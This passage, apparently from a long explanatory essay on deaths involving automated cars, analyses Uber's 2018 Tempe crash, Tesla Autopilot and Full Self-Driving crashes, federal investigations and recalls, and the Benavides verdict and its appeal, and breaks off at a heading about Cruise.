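| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The car lost a little speed in the last seconds only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her label, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object while she walked across the road. When a label lasted long enough for the software to register movement, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the observed movement of someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian.

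The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Under Uber's emergency rules, the car held off for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, roughly three-quarters of what the Volvo could manage on that road. The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

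Under these rules the car would brake hard to avoid a collision but not to reduce the speed of one it couldn't avoid. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the pause began. If it had started braking then, building up to its own 0.7 g limit as quickly as Uber's later software allows, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, a speed at which most pedestrians survive.

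Uber had introduced the pause because it feared false alarms. The concern was reasonable, since other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, and braking hard for obstacles that aren't there makes such crashes more likely. The NTSB accepted that a pause might make technical sense in an unfinished system, but it found that Uber had made the testing more dangerous by not having the car brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

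The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the Volvo's brakes had no way of choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

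Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo said the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

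### The operator and her employer

With Volvo's system off and its own braking restricted, Uber relied on Vasquez. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards where she had put the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. On the final lap, she looked down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed.

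Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the system's status, but the tablet's data contradicted her.

The board named the supervisor's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight, Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine. The human-factors consultant Marc Green objects to that ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He thinks the board correctly explains that dozens of routine laps inevitably dull a supervisor's vigilance, but then inexplicably makes the supervisor the main cause.

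Green's objection is persuasive on prevention but understates Vasquez's responsibility. She had driven the loop 73 times with the system on, which would wear down anyone's attention, but she also chose to stream a show when she knew that Uber banned phone use. With 254 operators in Tempe, Uber had to expect that some of them would do the same. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car, but it dismissed only nine of the 18 and gave the other nine more training.

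Uber caught those 18 even though it rarely checked. Its managers usually watched the recordings from inside the cars only after somebody reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that they had ever watched Vasquez's.

Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people. The second sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for making notes and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. According to Fortune (2018), which cited the New York Times, some employees had raised safety concerns about the change. A second person watching a laptop might not have seen Herzberg in time, but Vasquez would have found it much harder to stream a show with a colleague beside her.

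Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Operators could drive for up to ten hours a day. Arizona did not ask about any of this, because a developer with a person in the car did not have to apply for a permit.

### What Uber's staff had warned about

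On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, warned that the company's self-driving cars were routinely in accidents, usually because of the operator or the technology. According to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*, he sent the warning to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, six other executives and company lawyers. Miller wrote that cars had been damaged on almost half the days in February. He thought they "shouldn't be hitting things" as often as once every 15,000 miles.

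Miller had worked on Google's self-driving cars. According to Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death*, he complained that Uber seldom dismissed operators for repeated bad driving, which fits its treatment of the 18 phone users. Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* reports that he also said Uber had failed to investigate near misses properly and that one of its cars had veered onto the pavement and kept going. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he proposed putting a second person back in every car. Uber could not have retrained its operators in the five days before Herzberg's death, but it could have restored the second person by running half as many cars.

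Uber's official crash count was much less alarming than Miller's account. The company's records listed 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Uber's car had hit something in only two. In one it struck a bent post in a bicycle lane, and in the other it struck a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. At the rate of damage Miller reported, there would be about 14 incidents in a single month. He may have counted scrapes that happened while people were driving, and some that the official list left out. Either way, a crash count for supervised cars measures the car and the operator together, so it can be low even when operators repeatedly have to prevent crashes.

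Interventions are a better measure of the software's performance. In March 2018 the New York Times obtained about 100 pages of Uber's documents, which indicated that the cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to 12News. Waymo reported about 5,600 miles per intervention in California. The two companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but that is unlikely to explain a more than 400-fold gap. At 13 miles per intervention, Vasquez would have needed to take over about once a lap, and she did take over once on the night of the crash, 19 minutes before it. Operators can evidently stop paying attention even when a car needs frequent help, if most of its failures are harmless.

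Uber's managers were also under pressure to show progress. Boing Boing (2018), quoting the New York Times, reports that the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving unit, and that the Arizona team wanted to give him a ride without any human intervention when he visited. A Business Insider investigation described ignored warnings and infighting, and found that some insiders were not surprised by Herzberg's death because they thought the car should not have been on public roads.

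Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving work until the company fired him in 2017, had put the learning argument bluntly while he was still at Google. Sarah Jeong, in *Uber’s former head of self-driving cars put safety second*, quotes an email he sent to Google's co-founder Larry Page in January 2016. Levandowski argued that the way to improve the software faster was to "deploy the first 1000 cars asap", and that the cars did not need redundant brakes and steering. He wrote that some of his colleagues seemed "afraid to ship".

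He is better known for a remark he denies making. According to Jeong, New York Magazine reported that after a driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, Levandowski told a group of Uber engineers, "I'm pissed we didn't have the first death." A later New Yorker profile by Charles Duhigg also portrayed him as a risk-taker, and KQED describes him as believing that progress requires accepting even big mistakes. The disputed remark is poor evidence about the Tempe crash, which happened after he had left Uber. The email is better evidence of his views because Waymo's lawyers produced it in their trade-secrets case against Uber. In it, he makes the learning argument and treats a safeguard as a cause of delay. Uber made a similar choice when it removed the second operator to run more cars.

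### Who faced consequences

Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city the next day. On 26 March Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test there, and in May the company closed its Tempe operation and laid off Vasquez. It also settled with Herzberg's family, so their case never went to a jury.

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign (Jones Day, 2019), so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Its county attorney, Polk (2019), concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. Clearing Uber removed the conflict, so she returned the case to Maricopa County to consider other charges. She also recommended an expert analysis of the crash video, which she thought probably did not accurately show what the person in the driver's seat could have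 seen. The NTSB later found that the road had been considerably easier to see than it appeared in the video.

In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony that KTNV says carries at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The court could reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour if she completed probation, which was due to end in July 2026.

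Only Vasquez was convicted, although the company that employed her had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, removed her colleague from the car and rarely checked on her. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. Raffi Krikorian, another former head of Uber's self-driving programme, has since argued that people are bad at supervising a machine that works almost perfectly. He did so after nearly dying in his own Tesla, according to The Verge's *Uber's former head of self-driving almost died using Tesla's FSD*.

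Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters and at no more than 25 mph. Each car now carried two trained people, and the one in the driver's seat worked at most four hours a shift. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if that person looked away for several seconds. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority. Uber also set up a safety department that was independent of the engineers. In December 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up in the same field, and invested $400 million in Aurora.

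### Did learning require the risk?

The learning argument can be used to excuse almost any single death. In the earlier example, a future fleet saves 3,000 lives a year, or about eight a day. If Uber's testing brought such a fleet forward by one day, the lives saved would seem to justify Herzberg's death. But the same calculation would also justify testing with a blindfolded operator in the car. The relevant comparison is between Uber's testing and the same test programme run with better precautions.

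The NTSB found that an attentive person could probably have avoided Herzberg or reduced the impact, which rules out the defence that Uber's test car added little to the ordinary danger of the road. Uber could have argued this if the car had had an attentive operator and working brakes, and Herzberg had stepped out too late for even the best driver to stop. Any car carries that risk, including a supervised test car. Drivers without any automation often kill people in circumstances similar to hers, since nearly three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and more than 70 percent happen away from junctions.

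Most of the missing precautions were cheap:

- Uber already had a camera in every car. Watching ten minutes of video a week for each of the 254 Tempe operators would have taken about 42 hours, roughly one full-time job.
- A chime when the operator looked away required a commercial camera system, which Uber bought after the crash.
- Keeping Volvo's braking on took engineering work, but Uber and Volvo finished it within nine months, while the cars were off public roads.
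- Sounding the alarm when the one-second pause began, instead of when it ended, would have required only a software change. It might not have saved Herzberg, because it would have given Vasquez barely a second to act.

If each of Uber's 40 Tempe cars ran for 100 hours a week and a second operator cost $30 an hour, Uber would have paid about $6.2 million a year for the second operators. That is nearly half the $13 million at which the Department of Transportation values a life, so on that basis the expense would have been worthwhile only if it prevented a death about every two years.

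That would be too much to spend on cars as safe as human drivers. Miller's figures imply that Uber's cars were driving around 200,000 miles a month, a pace at which human drivers would kill someone about once every 38 years. Uber's cars killed someone about five months after the company removed the second person. One death cannot establish a rate, and with several dozen developers testing cars at the time, one of them might have had an early death by bad luck. But Uber knew from its interventions that its car was much worse than a human driver. Keeping two operators in each car was also practical. In 2019 the NTSB reported that every company testing in Pennsylvania did so.

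Using one operator per car let Uber run more cars, but the extra miles probably taught it little. Its cars were driving 200,000 miles a month and operators were taking over about once every 13 miles, or about 15,000 times a month. That was probably far more failures than its engineers could study. Uber's best defence, that more miles meant faster learning, would be a serious argument if it had been short of miles.

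Uber also did not need to test on public roads to learn that people cross the street away from crosswalks. It trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that did this, and several operators told investigators that they often met jaywalkers while testing. Yet Uber had not designed its software to account for jaywalkers.

By September 2018, six months after the crash and before testing resumed, Uber had software that kept track of an object when its label changed and accounted for jaywalking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of the actual impact and braked in time. This shows that Uber could fix the faults that killed her without any more driving on public roads, though the company's own test of a case its engineers had studied closely does not prove that the software would protect every pedestrian.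 Although the crash is what revealed those faults, as a defender of the acceptable-risk argument could point out, a dummy on a test track could have revealed them too.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". Apart from any effect on public trust, the shortcuts slowed Uber down when they were meant to save time. The company lost nine months of road testing and then restarted on a single mile of road.

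Uber also never had a later, safer fleet whose saved lives could make up for the death. Some of its engineers' knowledge passed to Aurora, which began running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025. If those trucks turn out to save lives, Uber's years of testing may deserve part of the credit. Herzberg's death would deserve none unless it brought the trucks into service sooner. It probably delayed them, because it stopped Uber's testing for nine months.

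## Deaths in Tesla cars: investigators, recalls and juries

Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road, and she still looked away. Tesla leaves the same job to its customers, who have no manager and who bought the car partly because it makes driving less work. Since 2016, some of them have died while using its driver assistance, and others have killed bystanders. Tesla has consistently defended the software with the already-safer version of the acceptable-risk argument, but federal investigators and a Miami jury mostly considered whether Tesla could have prevented these deaths and kept the benefits.

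### Why better software may not mean fewer crashes

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. It kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, while the driver was supposed to watch for everything else. For years the car checked whether the driver was watching mainly by sensing whether their hands were turning the wheel slightly, which is a poor indication of where the driver is looking.

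The crash rate of such a system depends on how often the software would crash the car if nobody stepped in, and how often the driver fails to step in. Suppose the software would cause 1,000 crashes in a million miles, and drivers fail to prevent one in 1,000 of them. That makes one crash per million miles. If engineers improve the software until it would cause only 100 crashes, but drivers relax and fail to prevent one in 100, there is still one crash per million miles.

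The type of road also matters, because software built for motorways fails far more often at junctions. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere. According to The New York Times, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla was on Autopilot in December 2019 when it reached the end of the Gardena Freeway in Los Angeles, where there is a set of traffic lights. It left the freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves. Nobody had touched the brakes for six minutes. When the newspaper's reporter later repeated the drive in a rented Tesla, the car also passed the flashing signs at 74 mph and slowed only when a pickup truck cut in front of it.

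### Four deaths between 2016 and 2019

The NTSB investigated three of the best-known crashes. In each of them the person who died was the one supervising the car.

Joshua Brown's Model S was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across the highway. The car went under the trailer without braking. Brown had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute drive, and the car had sensed his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the truck driver for not giving way and Brown for relying too heavily on the automation. It also listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the design had let him stop paying attention for so long.

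Walter Huang's Model X steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, into the space where an exit splits from the freeway. It sped up to 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier. Huang had a game running on his phone, and he neither braked nor steered. The state had not repaired a crash cushion there after an earlier collision, and the NTSB thought a working one would probably have saved him. His family settled its lawsuit on the eve of trial, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

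Jeremy Banner's crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 was almost a repeat of Brown's. He switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before a truck crossed the highway in front of his Model 3, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for the last eight seconds. It passed under the trailer at nearly 70 mph and kept going for hundreds of feet. Nearly three years after Brown's death, Autopilot still did not stop for a truck crossing its path, and drivers could still use it on roads with cross traffic.

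On 25 April 2019, Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at a T-junction in Key Largo. George McGee was driving home in a Tesla on Autopilot along an unlit two-lane road. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that Tesla and the victims' side largely accepted. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple, killing Benavides Leon and badly injuring Angulo.

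In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had shut him out 23 times for inattention. The court calls these shutouts "strikeouts". He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and using Autopilot again. On the final trip he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

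### What the safety board asked for

In September 2017, after investigating Brown's death, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and find a better way to tell whether drivers were paying attention. The board can recommend changes but cannot require them. The other five companies replied, but Tesla had sent no formal reply 881 days later, when the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, complained about it at the public hearing on Huang's death.

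During the Banner investigation, Tesla told the board that limits on where a system operates do not apply to Level 2 cars, because the driver decides where the system is suitable. This follows from the legal rule that the supervising human is the driver. But it leaves the decision to a driver the system has encouraged to relax, and a bystander such as Benavides Leon had no say in it.

Both changes were technically possible. General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017, with a camera that tracked the driver's eyes and a map that limited the system to divided highways. In 2021, Tesla began using the cabin camera in some of its cars to monitor drivers.

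Musk doubted the value of monitoring drivers because of the claim that Autopilot saved lives. In April 2019, the month of the Key Largo crash, he said that monitoring makes sense for a system no more reliable than a person, according to The New York Times. If the system is dramatically better, he said, "monitoring does not help much." But Tesla's crash figures covered the software and the supervising driver together, so his argument against enforcing supervision relied on results that supervision had helped produce.

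### The federal investigation and the recall of 2 million cars

After Huang's death, the NTSB also asked NHTSA to decide whether Autopilot's design posed an unreasonable risk, the test for a safety defect. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 because a series of Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles, and closed it in April 2024.

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, reviewed 956 Tesla crashes reported up to August 2023. It excluded about half, for instance because another driver was at fault or there was too little data, leaving 467. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. In most of the others, the car ran off the road on a slippery surface or after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

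NHTSA concluded that drivers using Autopilot were not engaged enough, and that Tesla was unusual in the industry for combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on use. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. In 59 of the crashes it could study closely, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact, which is usually enough time to brake, and in 19 of those it would have been visible for at least ten.

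The count is probably too low. NHTSA noted that Tesla's cars mainly report crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and that only about 18 percent of crashes known to the police do so.

A Tesla supporter could accept all these findings and still believe that Autopilot saves lives on balance, because people would also have died if Americans had driven themselves for the billions of miles they have driven with it. NHTSA did not have to decide whether it does, because a car that is safer overall can still have a defect. The claim that Autopilot saves lives had been more useful to Tesla in January 2017, when NHTSA closed the Brown investigation without ordering a recall and published the 40 percent figure that was later discredited.

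In December 2023, with the investigation still open, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. That same week, the company had said that not offering Autopilot more widely would be morally indefensible. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but it sent out a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on Autosteer away from highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. A driver with McGee's record would probably have lost it for a time. Adding the suspension cost Tesla little beyond writing the software, and the company could have sent the same update to McGee's car in 2019.

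The update still let drivers use Autopilot on roads Tesla had not designed it for. In PBS News Hour's *The self-driving safety concerns that led to Tesla recall* (2023), the *Washington Post* reporter Faiz Siddiqui explained that NHTSA considered such limits complex and demanding to enforce, and that Tesla did not want to burden drivers with restrictions. He said part of the feature's appeal was that the car seemed to drive itself. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

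### Full Self-Driving after 2023

Unlike Tesla's other system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can also turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights. Regulators have been concerned about its traffic violations as well as its crashes. In early 2022 Tesla withdrew a setting that let cars roll slowly through stop signs, and in February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could make them break traffic rules at junctions.

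In November 2023 a Model Y using the system killed a 71-year-old woman beside a highway at Rimrock, Arizona. She had stopped to help after an earlier crash, and the low sun was shining towards the Tesla. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into how the system performs in glare, fog and dust. It has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles, the last stage before it can press for a recall, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A second investigation, opened in October 2025, began with 58 reports of cars that ignored traffic lights, drifted into oncoming traffic or turned from the wrong lane.

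Tesla's safety statistics may influence how these inquiries end. In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, urged NHTSA not to rely on Tesla's "hand-picked metrics" in judging Full Self-Driving (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). Their objection is sound even if the software is good, because a crash rate averaged over all conditions could look excellent while the car remained dangerous for the few minutes a day when the sun is low.

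Tesla settled with the Arizona woman's family in June 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Pedestrian Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*), so no jury will decide in her case whether a camera-based system that glare can blind was defective.

A fatal 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, is weaker evidence against Tesla than the headlines suggested. A Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said the car had been on Autopilot, and her family sued both him and Tesla (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB found that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). After a fatal crash, a driver has a motive to blame the software, and may also be sincerely wrong about what it was doing. Counts of Autopilot deaths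 that rely on drivers' statements are therefore likely to include some that Autopilot did not cause.

The second happened at about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October, when a Tesla hit a 71-year-old man who was trying to cross Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. The 26-year-old driver said he was using Full Self-Driving. Highway patrol officers who watched the car's video said the Tesla was doing 70 mph, and braked and steered left before its right front corner struck the man. At least one other vehicle then hit him and did not stop. Officers did not cite the Tesla's driver at the scene, but the investigation was still open.

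At 70 mph a car covers about 100 feet a second, and many attentive drivers would also have hit a man crossing a dark motorway. In a count of net lives saved, this death counts against Full Self-Driving only if a human driver in the same car would have avoided him. The video might be enough to determine that, if it shows when he first became visible and how soon the car reacted.

### The Benavides trial

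Until 2025 Tesla had done well when Autopilot cases reached a jury. In the first trial over a fatal crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School. Benavides was the first such case in which the victim was a bystander. Tesla could still blame the driver, but it could not argue that the victim had ignored a warning.

The lawyers for Benavides Leon's family and Angulo argued that the 2019 Model S was defectively designed because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads Tesla had not designed it for, checked their hands but not their eyes, and did not brake automatically for objects outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

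Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, and much of the evidence came from McGee himself. He told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign, and he later testified that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to react to stop signs. Missy Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that he might have been looking for his phone even in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot. But McGee also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Drivers without steering assistance drop their phones too, but their cars drift when they look down, which gives them a reason to look up again quickly.

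On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, made up of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

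Judge Beth Bloom had let the jury consider punitive damages because she thought it could find that Tesla had acted in "reckless disregard of human life for the sake of developing their product", as well as for profit (Fortune (2025)). The learning version of the acceptable-risk argument uses product development to justify early deaths, whereas Bloom treated it as a possible motive for recklessness. Tesla could have replied that developing Autopilot would save lives, but that would not explain why the system had to be usable on an unlit county road while it improved.

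Tesla's handling of the crash data also damaged its position. Electrek reports that an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and that in October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned the company for violations she called "willful". Tesla had argued in August that the accusation of a cover-up was false and had inflamed the jury. This matters beyond the case because Tesla's safety claims also rest on data that outsiders cannot check.

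### Do such verdicts cost lives?

Tesla made the delay version of the argument when it asked the court to overturn the verdict. Tesla (2025) said that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting countless others, and that holding carmakers liable for those few drivers would "cost lives both now and in the long run." Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

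On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla. According to Electrek, they mainly argue that excessive punitive damages deter innovation that benefits society. They asked the court to find for Tesla or order a new trial, or failing that, to strike out the punitive damages or cut them to three times the compensatory damages that Tesla itself owes.

The plaintiffs said that the Model S needed driver cameras and limits on where it could go because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that a carmaker could therefore have reduced its risk of being sued by leaving out driver assistance, even if that meant more deaths. The Chamber calls the result an "innovation tax".

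Carmakers have an incentive to leave features out, because people can sue over a feature that harmed them, while a company usually pays nothing for omitting one. If courts made carmakers pay for every death connected with a new system, some useful systems would never reach the market.

If Tesla had to pay as much as in the Benavides case for each of 13 fatal crashes, roughly the number in which NHTSA counted 14 deaths, its share of compensatory damages would come to about $550 million, or $280 for each of the 2 million recalled cars. Adding the same punitive damages each time would bring the total to about $3.2 billion, or $1,600 a car. Both figures are probably too high, because Tesla has won some trials and settled other cases for undisclosed sums. Compensatory damages alone would be unlikely to keep a popular feature off the market, but punitive damages on this scale in every case might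 well keep it out of a cheaper car with a thinner profit.

But the argument compares Autopilot with no Autopilot, while two of the three alleged defects concerned Autopilot's lack of adequate limits. Suppose the system had prevented 30 deaths and caused 14, a net saving of 16 lives. If better monitoring and road limits would have avoided ten of the 14 deaths but lost two of the 30 lives saved, the net saving would have been 24. Such limits are worth having as long as they save more lives than they lose. Tesla would have trouble claiming that they lose many, because its own manual told drivers not to use Autosteer on roads like the one in Key Largo. NHTSA likewise demanded safer airbags without taking airbags off the market.

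The Chamber has a stronger argument about the third alleged defect. Braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false alarms and therefore more rear-end crashes, and a jury that has just heard about one victim is in a poor position to judge that tradeoff.

Tesla also says that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the plaintiffs' experts could not name one with all the features they wanted. Super Cruise had two of the three features. It was a rare and expensive option, which supports the Chamber's point that such features were not standard, but it also shows that a carmaker could sell driver assistance with both limits.

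### How much Tesla may have to pay

The dispute over punitive damages depends partly on an earlier Florida ruling. In February 2025, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal barred Jeremy Banner's widow from seeking punitive damages over his death (*Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the court reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Florida allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only for conduct close to criminal recklessness. Tesla argues that the two cases are the same in every way that matters, so the federal court must follow the state ruling.

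The main difference is that Banner was the driver and Benavides Leon was a bystander, who could not see warnings on a Tesla's screen. That is a good reason to treat her family's claim to compensation as stronger. It matters less for punitive damages, which depend on what Tesla knew and how it behaved. Tesla knew much the same in both cases, since the crashes happened eight weeks apart.

Florida law also generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The judge compared the $200 million in punitive damages with the full $129 million in compensatory damages, so the award was well under the cap. Tesla and its supporters want the cap based only on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The Chamber argues that if the cap is based on the full amount, a defendant 1 percent responsible for $1 million in damages would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million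 in punitive damages.

| If the appeals court... | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| upholds the judgment | $200 million | $243 million |
| caps the award at three times Tesla's share | $128 million | $170 million |
| limits it to the amount of Tesla's share | $43 million | $85 million |
| follows the Banner ruling | None | $43 million |
| finds for Tesla on liability | None | Nothing |

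Under the attorneys general's fallback position, Tesla would still owe $170 million. If owing $243 million would deter companies from developing useful inventions, owing $170 million probably would too. The cap is therefore better defended as a rule that Florida's legislature chose than as a protection for innovation. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) relies less on innovation and argues that nothing Tesla did was bad enough to justify punitive damages.

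The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. A Florida Senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could file it again.

### After the verdict

In 2023 Musk vowed to fight Autopilot lawsuits in court, but Tesla has settled more of them since the Benavides verdict. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Tesla settled a case over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, 31, whose Model S hit a parked fire engine on a California freeway at about 70 mph in February 2023. The crash seriously injured his brother Caleb. The settlement terms are confidential.

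The Mendoza family had argued that the name "Autopilot" and Musk's public claims misled customers. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria called the name misleading and let their claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go forward, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). At trial, a jury could have heard years of Musk's promises, including his remark that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver. Customers with financial complaints have had less success. In October 2026 a federal appeals court blocked a class action over Tesla's statement that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving, largely because of where the statement appeared on the company's website.

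Telling customers that Autopilot drives more safely than they do can make it less safe, because any advantage it has depends on drivers who keep watching, and those who believe the claim have less reason to watch. In the earlier example, drivers who missed one dangerous moment in 100 cancelled out a tenfold improvement in the software. If Tesla's advertising led them to miss one in 50, there would be twice as many crashes as before the improvement.

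It is hard to say how often this has happened. Electrek blames Tesla's marketing for McGee's belief that the car would protect him, but the court found no evidence that he had seen Tesla's commercial or heard Musk's claims about the car. He thought he had probably watched online videos, including one of people driving Teslas without their hands on the wheel. Dave Key, the owner who hit a parked police car, told The New York Times that he had been in a "false sense of security". David Alford, the Fresno engineer who reported the red-light fault, knew people who used Full Self-Driving to get home after drinking.

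A drunk owner who lets the software drive may be less dangerous than if he drove unaided, and some of the lives Tesla saves may be on such trips. But he is more dangerous than he would be in a taxi, which Alford says these owners would otherwise have taken.

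## Driverless taxis after Cruise's 2023 crash

When a driverless taxi crashes, the company has no one at the wheel to blame, but it can still blame other drivers, often with good reason. Cruise and Waymo, the two companies that have run large driverless fleets in American cities, have both had serious crashes that a human driver started. One of these, in October 2023, began Cruise's collapse. Waymo has been in several such crashes since the start of 2025 and has recalled its cars repeatedly, yet it now carries passengers in 15 metropolitan areas.

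### The crash and what Cruise left out

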